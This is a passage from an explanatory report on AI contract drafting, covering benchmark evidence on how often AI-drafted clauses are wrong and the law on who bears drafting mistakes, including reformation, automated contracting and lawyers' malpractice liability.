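Mik's point about effort is harder to answer. Models save lawyers time on writing but not on reading, and lawyers can't test a contract by running it, as programmers test code. Lawyers who adapt their own template already know most of the text and can focus on their changes. They have to read all of an AI draft and check for missing clauses. If the tool rewrites the whole document in each round, they have to repeat this each time unless they compare the versions and check every difference.

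## How often are AI-drafted clauses wrong, compared with lawyers' own?

The more often AI drafts are wrong, the more checking they need, but lawyers make mistakes too. In the most direct test so far, from September 2025, the best AI drafting tools did about as well as the lawyers. Most newer tests don't include lawyers.

### Lawyers and tools on the same tasks

LegalBenchmarks.ai, a group that compares legal AI tools, gave lawyers and 13 AI tools 30 drafting tasks based on real contract work. Each of the 450 drafts either passed or failed on reliability. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports that the lawyers' first drafts passed 56.7% of the time. The pass rate was 70% for the best lawyer and 73.3% for the best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

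The best tool passed 22 of the 30 tasks (73.3%) and the best lawyer passed 21 (70%), a difference of one task. With so few tasks, a score of 22 is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 56% to 86%. The highest score among 13 tools is also likely to owe something to luck. If every tool had a true pass rate of 60% and their results were independent, the top scorer would still reach about 75% on average. The test is decent evidence that good tools were roughly level with lawyers on first drafts, but weak evidence about which tool was best.

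LegalBenchmarks.ai also reported that lawyers who used AI passed 61.5% of the time. No number of passes out of 30 drafts gives that rate, so it must be based on a different number of drafts. A gain of five points could easily be noise.

The widest gap was in warnings. Legal AI tools gave explicit warnings about legal risk 83% of the time and general chatbots 55%, while the lawyers gave none. A client who asks for an unenforceable penalty clause needs such a warning. The lawyers' zero may partly reflect the task, since a lawyer asked for a draft might hand over only the draft and raise any concerns in a phone call. A tool that warns about nearly everything can also score well on this measure without being much help.

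### Scoring a clause by its worst defect

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, measured how often individual clauses go wrong. They picked 22 types of clause common in technology contracts, such as warranties and liability caps, and 34 ways a clause can fail. They wrote a prompt for every combination of clause type and failure in three kinds of contract: between businesses, with consumers and with governments. They gave all 2,244 prompts to four lightweight models, the cheap, fast kind a company might use to draft in bulk.

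Each clause got a score from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in a lawsuit) on nine dimensions, including enforceability, completeness and fit with the deal. Its final score was the worst of the nine:

R(x) = max s_d(x), where s_d(x) is clause x's score on dimension d.

Suppose a liability cap scores 1 on eight dimensions and 4 on completeness because it lacks the carve-out for data breaches. Its average score of 1.3 looks nearly perfect, but its final score is 4, which Narayanan and Singh class as high risk. Scoring a clause by its worst defect suits contracts. In the software example, good grammar elsewhere in the clause would not have reduced the customer's $2,800,000 gap.

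| Model | Ready to use (score 1) | High risk (score 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Only seven clauses in the test scored 5. The largest group, 36%, scored 3, meaning they were ambiguous or risky enough to need a lawyer's attention. Consumer contracts did worst, with 27% of clauses scoring 4, compared with 19% for government contracts. Even GPT-5.4 Nano, the strongest model, sometimes capped a provider's liability at the fees paid and left out exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property.

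These figures probably overstate the error rate in everyday drafting, because each prompt targeted a particular failure. Scoring each clause by its worst defect also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly gave a 4 or 5 once in 100 scores, nearly 9% of flawless clauses would be rated high risk, because each clause gets nine scores and one wrong score is enough.

Three language models scored each clause, then ranked one another's answers anonymously, and the top-ranked answer became the score. One of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also among the models under test, but it came last, so any bias towards itself did not lift it above the others. Humans checked about 10% of the outputs, some of them chosen because they looked severe or unusual. Narayanan and Singh left for future work the question of how much different graders agree.

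They also did not tie the test to any one country's law, although enforceability often depends on it. They report 8,956 scored outputs, but the rows of their risk table add up to 8,869, a 1% gap that is too small to affect the results. The bigger limitation is that no lawyers drafted the same clauses, so there is no human rate to compare with 12.8% or 27.9%.

### From one clause to a whole contract

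A low error rate per clause can still mean a high error rate per contract. If each clause independently has a 2% chance of containing an error, a 30-clause contract has about a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98³⁰).

| Error rate per clause | Chance of at least one error in 30 clauses |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 79% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster. For example, a tool that misidentifies which side it is drafting for may get a dozen clauses wrong. Clustering leaves the average at 0.6 errors per contract but concentrates them in fewer contracts. In the extreme case, where a contract's clauses are either all right or all wrong, only 2% of contracts would contain an error.

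*Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) describes a test by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, that involved answering questions about existing contracts rather than drafting new ones. Lawyers mostly made one-off slips, such as swapping buyer and seller, while models' mistakes followed patterns, such as assuming facts that the contract did not contain. If the same holds for drafting, a reviewer who finds one mistake in an AI draft has good reason to look for others like it.

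### Newer models and harder tasks

The same compounding appears in tests of the strongest models of late 2026. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark contains 120 private tasks across 24 areas of legal practice. A typical task from the public set requires a report on the contracts of a company about to be bought. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion on that task's checklist.

In November 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran the benchmark on 44 models. According to *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. If missed criteria were independent, tasks with about 35 criteria each would have roughly that pass rate.

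Scores have risen quickly. In May 2026 the best model passed 7.1% of tasks, according to Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*. Some of the rise may be because Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. Those criteria could have blocked up to 17 of the 120 tasks, so removing them could raise a model's score by up to 14 percentage points, but only if it passed all 17 tasks.

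Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a stricter rule: a task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an invention that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The top score was 20.8%, for OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2. The rule seems to have changed the rankings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same in both versions (16.3% at Vals AI and 15.0% at Artificial Analysis), while Meta's Muse Wonder Full dropped from 23.3% to 13.1%. Muse Wonder Full produced 0.62 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two testers also used different AI judges, which may explain part of the drop. The stricter rule is more sensible for documents that people will sign.

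Neither tester gave the tasks to lawyers, and many of the tasks call for reports or memos instead of binding documents. A careful lawyer might also miss one criterion in 35 on most tasks, so a 27% pass rate may not be low by comparison.

RedlineBench is closer to contract work and to the problem of misaligned clauses. The AI training company micro1 built it with Crosby, a law firm that uses AI to review contracts. Models act for one side in a simulated negotiation over a software contract. They receive that side's playbook and return a redline, a copy of the contract with their proposed changes marked. Three AI judges then check each redline against criteria that attorneys wrote while negotiating the same deals.

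The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 50.5%. All four models scored lowest, between 18% and 30%, when making the first changes to a clean draft, even though attorneys agreed most about what mattered at that stage. In one scenario, the clause limiting liability was among the points attorneys agreed on most clearly.

The models also accepted too many of the other side's changes. They accepted 80% to 99% of the changes the attorneys would have accepted, but rejected only 6% to 50% of those the attorneys would have rejected. A drafting tool with this tendency, acting for the customer in the software contract, would probably leave the supplier's 12-month cap in place.

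The attorneys wrote the reference answers, so they were not scored themselves, and a different group of attorneys would not have scored 100%. Both companies also have something to gain from the result, since micro1 sells AI training data and Crosby sells legal work that combines AI with lawyers. The imbalance between accepting and rejecting is harder to dismiss, because the same models and judges produced both figures.

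A Japanese test suggests a similar weakness. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small model specialised in Japanese law. It implemented about 83% of the rows correctly when drafting a whole contract from a term sheet (a list of agreed terms), but when reviewing a clause from the other side, it raised only 24% of the points in the official commentary on the model contract. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model that also served as the judge, raised 48% of all the review points. Putting stated terms into a contract seems much easier for models than noticing what a client should object to.

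### What vendors count

Spellbook, which sells AI software for contracts, has published the largest study of mistakes in signed contracts. It examined more than 3,000 agreements, about 60,000 pages, that 520 organisations had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over two decades. It found drafting issues in 60% of the contracts, many of them minor (Carolino, 2026, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*).

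It is unclear how many of the issues were serious. Carolino says 2.5% of them significantly changed the agreement's meaning to at least one party's disadvantage. The press release, Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2026), classes 40% as high-risk. The contracts averaged roughly one issue each, so the first figure would mean fewer than 100 serious issues and the second more than 1,000.

If the contracts averaged 30 clauses and errors were independent, a 60% rate per contract would correspond to an issue in about 3% of clauses. If 2.5% of contracts had a serious error, fewer than one clause in 1,000 would have one. These rates aren't directly comparable with the lightweight models' much higher 12.8% to 27.9%, because the signed contracts had been negotiated and, in most cases, reviewed by lawyers on both sides, while the models' clauses were first drafts in response to difficult prompts.

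Spellbook could also count only errors visible in the text, so a contract missing a carve-out the client wanted would count as error-free. Spellbook concludes that AI review would improve accuracy, but a count of human errors does not test whether its product would have caught them.

In *LegalOn 2026 Contract Review Benchmark* (Melli, 2026), LegalOn, another vendor, compared its own product with 11 general-purpose models. According to Melli, the product came first on all 21 guidelines, which the company had chosen. The task was to review contracts, for example by checking whether a clinical trial agreement gives the sponsor at least 30 days to read a manuscript before publication. An AI judge compared two reviews at a time without being told which product had written them, and lawyers checked a sample of its verdicts.

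The rival models received the whole contract and every guideline at once, while LegalOn's product checked one guideline at a time. Much of the gap may therefore come from splitting up the task, which a careful user could do with any of the rivals. Most of the guidelines have a yes-or-no answer, so LegalOn could have led with how often each product was right, but its headline figures show how often the judge preferred its reviews.

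In Harvey's contract-reading test, the source for the different patterns of error, lawyers working with its product scored at least 5% higher than lawyers or the AI alone. But Harvey's researchers decided the correct answer whenever the lawyers and the product disagreed. The comparison would be more convincing if outsiders had made those decisions.

*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how vendors can easily produce favourable results without falsifying anything. They can define the task narrowly, pick examples that suit their product and report averages that hide weak spots. In one case the paper describes, academics found that a Thomson Reuters legal research tool hallucinated on 33% of their test questions. The company answered that its internal tests showed an error rate of about 10%, but outsiders did not know how it had built those tests, so they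 could not tell why the figures differed.

Thomson Reuters (2026) has since argued that attorneys' judgement of finished work is a different standard from a benchmark score. That is true, but the company benefits from the argument because its own benchmark score was poor.

### Who decides that a clause is wrong?

Competent graders will agree on factual errors, such as a reference to a clause that does not exist. But Guha and colleagues point out that lawyers have no universally accepted measure of what makes a contract good, so two reasonable tests can rank the same drafts differently.

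Expert graders often disagree even on simpler work. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a test in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide, and their marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. Written criteria make grading more consistent, which is why Harvey's benchmark and RedlineBench use them, but whoever writes the criteria decides what counts as a mistake. AI judges make it practical to apply the criteria thousands of times. According to *SoK*, however, no AI judge using such criteria is yet robust against answers written to manipulate it.

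Another approach is to show experts two answers and ask which is better. *SoK* describes a study in which attorneys judged answers written at three quality levels. Comparing the answers in pairs recovered the order better than scoring them against written criteria did. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that Stanford researchers used this method to test AI against law professors. Sixteen professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons without knowing who had written each answer, and preferred the AI's answer 75% of the time. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* says the test used 40 questions of the kind that first-year contract law students ask. The AI systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM.

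The result shows that these systems can explain contract law well, which is good evidence that they do more than imitate legal language. It is weaker evidence about drafting, because a professor can judge an explanation from the text alone, but a clause also has to match what the client wanted. Readers may well prefer the more polished of two drafts even if it lacks a carve-out the client needed.

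Guha and colleagues would prefer a well-funded independent body to test legal AI regularly on private data, so that vendors cannot train their products on the questions. They would base it on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested facial recognition systems this way since 1994. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis already publish results from private legal tasks, but the tasks come from Harvey, which sells legal AI.

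## Who is bound when the signed text is not what a party meant?

A party that signs a contract with an unnoticed drafting mistake is usually bound by the text, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Courts correct or cancel contracts in a few situations, but these depend mostly on what the other side knew or intended, and much less on how the mistake got into the draft.

### Why a signature binds

Under the objective theory of contract, a signature normally binds even someone who never read the text. Mik, though sceptical that language models can draft good contracts, accepts that under this approach it does not matter whether a person or a computer produced the words. Canadian law is similar. According to TC Walker Lawyers' *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence*, an AI-drafted contract can be enforceable if it has the ordinary elements of a valid contract, and using AI does not excuse the parties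 from their usual responsibilities.

*Artificial Incompetence* asks whether it is fair to enforce contracts drafted by models whose goals may not match their operator's. But refusing to enforce them would move the loss to the other party, who did not choose the tool and may have set its price based on the signed terms. Contract law already holds a client to the contract when its lawyer makes a mistake, and leaves the client to recover the loss from the lawyer.

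No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether these rules change when AI drafted the contract. The nearest decision concerns a chatbot's advice. In March 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, had followed ChatGPT's guidance to breach a $500 million acquisition agreement. The chat records were part of the evidence. In a dispute over an AI-drafted contract, saved prompts could likewise show what one side had asked for.

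### When courts correct or cancel a contract

If both parties made the same mistake about what the document contained, a court can rewrite it to match their real agreement. American lawyers call this reformation and English lawyers call it rectification. The party asking for it must prove that the two sides had agreed on something, that the document fails to express it, and that neither side realised this when they signed. Most American courts demand clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The earlier agreement need not have been a binding contract. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal held in *FSHC v GLAS Trust* that it is enough if the parties had told each other what they intended and still intended it when they signed.

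Careless reading does not normally rule out reformation, since people who read carefully seldom sign the wrong text. But a court will not reform a document to improve a bad bargain, or where doing so would take away rights that a third party bought in good faith.

Reformation works well for silent edits. Suppose two companies agree on the fifth draft of a contract. One asks its drafting tool to fix the numbering, the tool also changes a $1,000,000 liability cap to $100,000, and nobody notices before signing. Both companies thought they were signing the fifth draft, and they can produce it as proof. A clause that failed to match a party's intent from the start is much harder to correct, because no earlier draft has the correct wording.

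When only one party is mistaken, the contract usually stands. American courts may cancel it if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the deal, had a serious effect and was not a risk the mistaken party had accepted. Even then, the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. If the other side actually knew the document misstated the deal and kept quiet, a court may reform the contract instead.

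In *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), a lawyer being dismissed by a retailer secretly reworded his severance release so that he could still sue for age discrimination. The company accepted the document without noticing, and the Sixth Circuit restored the original meaning. A party whose drafting tool makes such a change by accident has not deceived anyone, but if the party notices the change before signing and says nothing, its position starts to look like the lawyer's.

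Courts can also correct an obvious slip by interpreting the contract. In *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009), the House of Lords required it to be clear both that something has gone wrong with the language and what a reasonable reader would take the parties to have meant. A carve-out that refers to "clause 14.3 (Data Breaches)" in a contract with 12 clauses meets the first condition. It meets the second if the data breach terms are plainly in clause 9, but perhaps not if the contract has no such terms.

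Finally, courts can refuse to enforce a term that is too unfair. Most American courts call a term unconscionable only if both its content and the way it was imposed were unfair, and a business with its own lawyer will rarely be able to show both. Consumers have more protection. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it significantly unbalances the parties' rights and obligations against the consumer. The Act would help someone who accepts a company's AI-written terms. But it covers only contracts with traders, and Alice was a private seller, so Bob could not have used it against the "as is" clause in ChatGPT's first draft.

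### Does it make sense to read unclear terms against their drafter?

Courts interpret a contract against the party that drafted it only where its terms are ambiguous. This rule comes last in the list of rules that the Indiana Supreme Court recited in 2025 in *Thomas v. Valpo Motors*, a dispute over a car sale. According to a column in Strip-Till Farmer, courts first read the contract as a whole and enforce clear terms as written.

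According to *Section 2.20 Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016), a passage from a Missouri contracts handbook, a party counts as the drafter in this sense if it adopted the language and submitted it to the other side, even if it did not write it. Someone who sends out a contract written by ChatGPT meets that test as easily as someone who sends out a standard form.

Whether it makes sense to read vague terms against the party that used AI to draft them depends on the reason for the rule. If the aim is to punish people who write vague terms to their own advantage, the rule fits AI drafts badly, because the user may not know that a term is vague. But the rule also puts the loss on the side best able to prevent it. That reason applies fully to AI drafts, because the user can ask for clearer wording before anyone else sees the draft.

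The contra proferentem rule, which reads ambiguous terms against their drafter, helps less when nobody can say who drafted them. Alice and Bob's contract has this problem because they prompted ChatGPT together, and so may a clause that two companies each edit with an AI tool. Negotiated contracts raised the same difficulty long before AI. Sprintlaw, a law firm, writes that the rule has a very limited role in heavily negotiated commercial contracts in the UK. *Application of the Contra Proferentem Rule in Business Contract Interpretation* (Sugiastuti, Arsawan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a last resort for cases where two equally reasonable readings remain. Courts sometimes apply the rule beyond its limits, and *Against the Drafter* (Ghodoosi and Kastner, 2026) argues from an empirical study of the doctrine that this makes the law less predictable.

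The rule can also hurt the party that used the tool. The software contract caps liability at "the Fees for the full five years", which could mean $1,000,000 or $200,000. The customer's lawyer sent the clause, so reading it against the customer would give $200,000. An English court might hesitate to do that, because English judges have also tended to read liability caps narrowly against the party relying on them, here the supplier.

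### The missing carve-out, with and without the emails

In version A of the software contract, emails recorded the deal the customer wanted, a $1,000,000 liability cap that didn't apply to data breaches. In version B, only the customer's lawyer knew the customer wanted those terms. In both versions, the signed text entitles the customer to $200,000 of its $3,000,000 loss.

| Way out | Version A | Version B |
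|---|---|---|
| Reformation for a shared mistake | Probably works, because the emails record a different deal | Fails, because the supplier meant what it signed |
| Relief because the other side knew of the mistake | Works only if the supplier noticed the change and kept quiet | Fails, because a 12-month cap is too common to raise suspicion |
| Correction of an obvious slip | Probably fails, because the clause reads normally | Fails for the same reason |
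| Unconscionability | Fails, because the customer's own lawyer proposed an ordinary business term | Fails for the same reason |
| Reading the clause against its drafter | Fails, because the clause is clear, and the customer's side drafted it | Fails for the same reason |

Reformation in version A would give the customer the full $3,000,000. The supplier's best defence is that the emails recorded an early position and that the customer later accepted a lower cap. The customer could answer that nobody discussed a change, and produce the prompt in which its lawyer asked for "a cap on the supplier's liability" without mentioning 12 months. The prompt helps to show that the low cap was an accident, but the customer still needs the emails to show what the supplier intended.

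The result also depends on what the emails covered. If the parties had agreed by email to the $1,000,000 cap but never mentioned data breaches, a court could restore only the cap, leaving the customer $2,000,000 short.

In version B the customer is probably bound. It can collect $200,000 from the supplier and has to seek the other $2,800,000 from its own lawyer through a malpractice claim. An English court might also ask whether the cap was reasonable, but a cap proposed by the customer's side would probably pass.

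### The General Motors filing

According to the Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Company* (2015), lawyers for General Motors mistakenly prepared a filing in 2008 that released the security for a loan of about $1.5 billion. They used no AI, and several people approved the documents.

General Motors had borrowed from two groups of lenders. The first deal, from 2001, raised about $300 million against 12 pieces of real estate. The second, from 2006, raised about $1.5 billion against other assets, including the equipment and fixtures at 42 sites. JPMorgan acted for both groups and had filed public notices of the lenders' claims. Lenders cancel such a notice by filing a termination statement that gives the notice's number.

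In September 2008 General Motors told its law firm, Mayer Brown, that it was about to pay off the 2001 deal. A partner passed the work to an associate, who asked a paralegal unfamiliar with the deal to search for notices filed against General Motors in Delaware. The paralegal found three. Two belonged to the 2001 deal, but the third was the main notice for the $1.5 billion loan. Neither the paralegal nor the associate realised this, and Mayer Brown drafted termination statements for all three.

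Mayer Brown sent the drafts to a managing director at JPMorgan, who had signed the documents for the 2006 loan, and to the bank's lawyers at Simpson Thacher. One of those lawyers replied, "Nice job on the documents", and asked only for a change in how the drafts described JPMorgan. The same lawyer then approved and signed an agreement that listed the three statements by number. General Motors paid off the 2001 deal on October 30, 2008, and the three statements were filed.

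The mistake came to light after General Motors went bankrupt in 2009. Its other creditors argued that the 2006 lenders had lost their priority over the assets. JPMorgan replied that nobody had intended to release that security, and the bankruptcy court agreed. On appeal, the Second Circuit asked the Delaware Supreme Court what state law required. The Delaware court answered that a lender has to authorise the filing but need not understand its effect, because lenders would otherwise have "little incentive to ensure the accuracy" of what they file. In January 2015 the Second Circuit held that JPMorgan had authorised the filing by reviewing and approving the drafts, so the filing was effective.

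The result would presumably have been the same if a drafting tool had picked the wrong notice, because the court considered JPMorgan's approval, not how the error arose. But a termination statement goes on a public register that other lenders consult, whereas a contract may affect only the parties who signed it. The customer in version A therefore has a better chance of correcting a shared mistake than JPMorgan had.

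The 2006 lenders also failed to recover from Mayer Brown, the law firm that made the mistake. Several of them sued the firm for malpractice and negligent misrepresentation, alleging that a second paralegal had spotted the mistake and told the associate, who ignored it. The Seventh Circuit assumed this was true and still upheld the dismissal of the case in *Oakland Police & Fire Retirement System v. Mayer Brown, LLP* (2017).

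Mayer Brown's client was General Motors. Under Illinois law, lawyers owe a duty to someone other than their client only if the main purpose of their work is to benefit or influence that person, such as someone who is to inherit under a will. The judges said that in any complex deal one side has to write the first draft of each document, and that doing so does not make its lawyer responsible to everyone else. JPMorgan had its own lawyers to check the drafts. The judges added that the lenders might have had claims against JPMorgan or Simpson Thacher, but they had sued neither.

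By the same reasoning, if the supplier's lawyer had drafted the software contract, the customer could not normally have sued that lawyer for leaving out the carve-out.

### Contracts that software concludes on its own

Software can also form a contract without anyone signing it, as when one company's stock system orders parts from another's. Most U.S. law on this predates language models. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Maine's version, in the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the terms.

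The Act attributes what the software does to the person using it. It also lets people who make a slip while dealing with the other side's software, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, undo the order if the software gave them no chance to correct it and they report the mistake promptly, return what they received and have not benefited from it. A company whose own software made the mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

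The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. According to the official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), it covers AI systems whose output is unpredictable. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes the system's actions to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected.

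Countries can soften this by adding an optional article. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the customer's AI agent had negotiated the software contract alone, the article probably would not protect the customer from a 12-month cap, which is a common term, but it might well protect them from a $200 cap.

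In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's highest court applied the law of mistake to trades made by computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own trading program placed most of the standing orders there. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which stopped placing orders. As orders ran out, the exchange's software wrongly treated two traders as unable to cover their loans and bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program defaulted to a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data, while the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

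B2C2 sold 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin in thirteen trades, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, filled orders were irreversible, so it argued that the trades were void because the two buyers had bought by mistake.

Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges, including Singapore's chief justice, ruled against Quoine. Under Singapore's common law, one party's mistake makes a contract void only if the mistake is about a term and the other party actually knew of it. Judges can also cancel a contract if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The majority held that the traders had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the trades.

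To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority also examined what its programmer knew from the writing of the program until the trades, since no person had been aware of the trades as they happened. The programmer had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had not foreseen the failure. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental mistake at once.

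The majority's approach is harder to apply to language models. The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the programmer's intentions were a reasonable guide to what it did. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how Singapore's rules would work for systems without this property. The developer of a language model will know nothing about a particular deal. The judges also allowed for the knowledge of whoever runs the software, which could mean the company that deploys an AI agent. But a company could then benefit from never looking at what its agent agrees to. The optional article in the UNCITRAL text deals with this better, because it also covers what the company should have known.

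Parties can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance what happens when software goes wrong. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Quoine had tried something similar. A risk statement on its website said that it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this gave it no right to cancel B2C2's trades.

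## When does a lawyer have to pay for a drafting error, and will insurance cover it?

In version B of the software contract, the customer has to sue its own lawyer for the missing $2,800,000. It can easily show that the lawyer made a mistake, but it will have a harder time showing that the mistake cost money, because the supplier might have refused the carve-out if asked.

### What the client has to prove

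GBW Law's *Establishing Causation* lists four elements of a malpractice claim: duty, breach, causation and damages. The lawyer must have owed the client a duty of care and done worse work than a reasonably competent lawyer would have. That failure must have caused a loss the client can put a figure on.

Clients who sue their own lawyer seldom have trouble showing that the lawyer owed them a duty, but the lenders who sued General Motors' law firm lost because it owed them none. Breach does not depend on how the mistake got into the draft. A lawyer who was told to leave liability for data breaches uncapped and delivered a contract that capped it has breached the duty, whether a drafting tool or a paralegal left the words out. Texas Bar Practice's *Understanding and Mitigating AI-Related Liability and Risk in Legal Practice* warns that relying on unchecked AI output can support a malpractice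 claim if the error harms the client's case. Breach is harder to prove when the client gave no instruction, because the client then usually needs an expert witness to testify that a competent lawyer would have raised the point.

The main obstacle in claims about deals is proving that the lawyer's error caused the client's loss, as a California case from before language models shows. Michael Viner and Deborah Raffin Viner founded Dove Audio, an audiobook company, and in 1997 sold much of their stake to an investment firm. Charles Sweet, a partner at the Washington firm Williams & Connolly who was not licensed in California, negotiated the final contracts. The contracts neither preserved the company's promise to cover the Viners' legal liabilities nor left them free to use their celebrity contacts in film and television, though the Viners believed they did both.

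In California, a client who sues a lawyer over a deal must show that, without the lawyer's negligence, it would more likely than not have obtained a better deal or been better off with no deal. The state's Supreme Court applied this test in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003). A jury had found seven acts of malpractice and awarded the Viners $13,291,532, although they had not tried to prove that the buyer would have accepted better terms. An appeal court ruled that they did not have to, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

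The Viners objected that this forces clients to rely on the other party to the deal, who by then is often an opponent. The court answered that clients can use circumstantial evidence and do not need the other party's admission. It added that difficulty of proof cannot justify holding lawyers liable for losses that careful work would not have prevented.

In *Viner v. Sweet* (2004), the California Court of Appeal then cut the Viners' award to $515,760, about 4% of the jury's figure. The buyer's negotiator, Ronald Lightstone, had testified that he would not have agreed to unlimited cover for the Viners' liabilities or to several other terms they wanted. A dissenting judge noted that the jury was free to disbelieve Lightstone. The majority replied that disbelieving him would not prove that he would have agreed. The Viners had evidence that they would have walked away if they had understood the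 limits on using their contacts, but none that walking away would have left them richer. Two of the seven claims survived, and the law firm had conceded that there was enough evidence for both.

### How the $2,800,000 gap shrinks

The customer in version B has to prove how the supplier would have responded if the lawyer had requested the $1,000,000 cap and the carve-out. The table starts from that hypothetical request and shows what the customer lost because the lawyer never made it.

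| What would have happened | Calculation | Loss the lawyer caused |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier accepts both terms | $3,000,000 − $200,000 | $2,800,000 |
| The supplier offers a separate $2,000,000 cap for data breaches, and the customer signs | $2,000,000 − $200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| The supplier accepts the $1,000,000 cap but refuses the carve-out, and the customer signs | $1,000,000 − $200,000 | $800,000 |
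| The supplier insists on 12 months' fees, and the customer signs | $200,000 − $200,000 | $0 |
| The supplier refuses, and the customer pays a rival $50,000 a year more for software that suffers no breach | $2,800,000 − (5 × $50,000) | $2,550,000 |

The second and third outcomes are realistic, because software suppliers often resist unlimited liability for data breaches and offer a higher cap instead. The best evidence would be the terms the supplier gave other customers of similar size. If most of them had the carve-out, a court could infer that this customer would have got it too. The supplier's managers may well testify, as Lightstone did, that they would have refused, since admitting otherwise would help every future customer who asks for the same term.

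In the last row, the customer must prove both that it would have walked away and that the rival's software would have been safe. If the rival would have suffered the same breach under the same cap, walking away would have gained the customer nothing.

Under the California rule, a small change in the evidence can greatly change the award. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the supplier would have accepted both terms, and otherwise it would have accepted only the $1,000,000 cap. The customer cannot show that the supplier would more likely than not have accepted the carve-out, so it recovers $800,000. If the chance had been 60%, the customer would recover the full $2,800,000.

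English courts would reach a figure in between. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a buyer complained that its solicitors had failed to warn it about a missing protection in a purchase contract. The Court of Appeal held that clients must prove what they themselves would have done, but only need to show a real chance that the other side would have agreed. The court discounts the damages to reflect that chance. If the chance were 40%, the customer would get 0.4 × $2,800,000 + 0.6 × $800,000 = $1,600,000.

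The customer's own conduct could reduce any of these sums. The Supreme Court of California quoted with approval a scholar's view that courts should deny recovery if the client already knew about the problem. A customer that understood the 12-month cap and signed anyway would struggle to blame its lawyer. In many American states, the lawyer could argue that a customer that never read the clause shares the fault, though people hire lawyers partly to read contracts for them.

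### Most public cases are about court filings

Courts have punished many lawyers for AI mistakes, nearly always in papers filed in court. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of such decisions.

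*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had logged 2,334 decisions by late November 2026. He counts decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged, so the total doesn't show how many lawyers were punished. It also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

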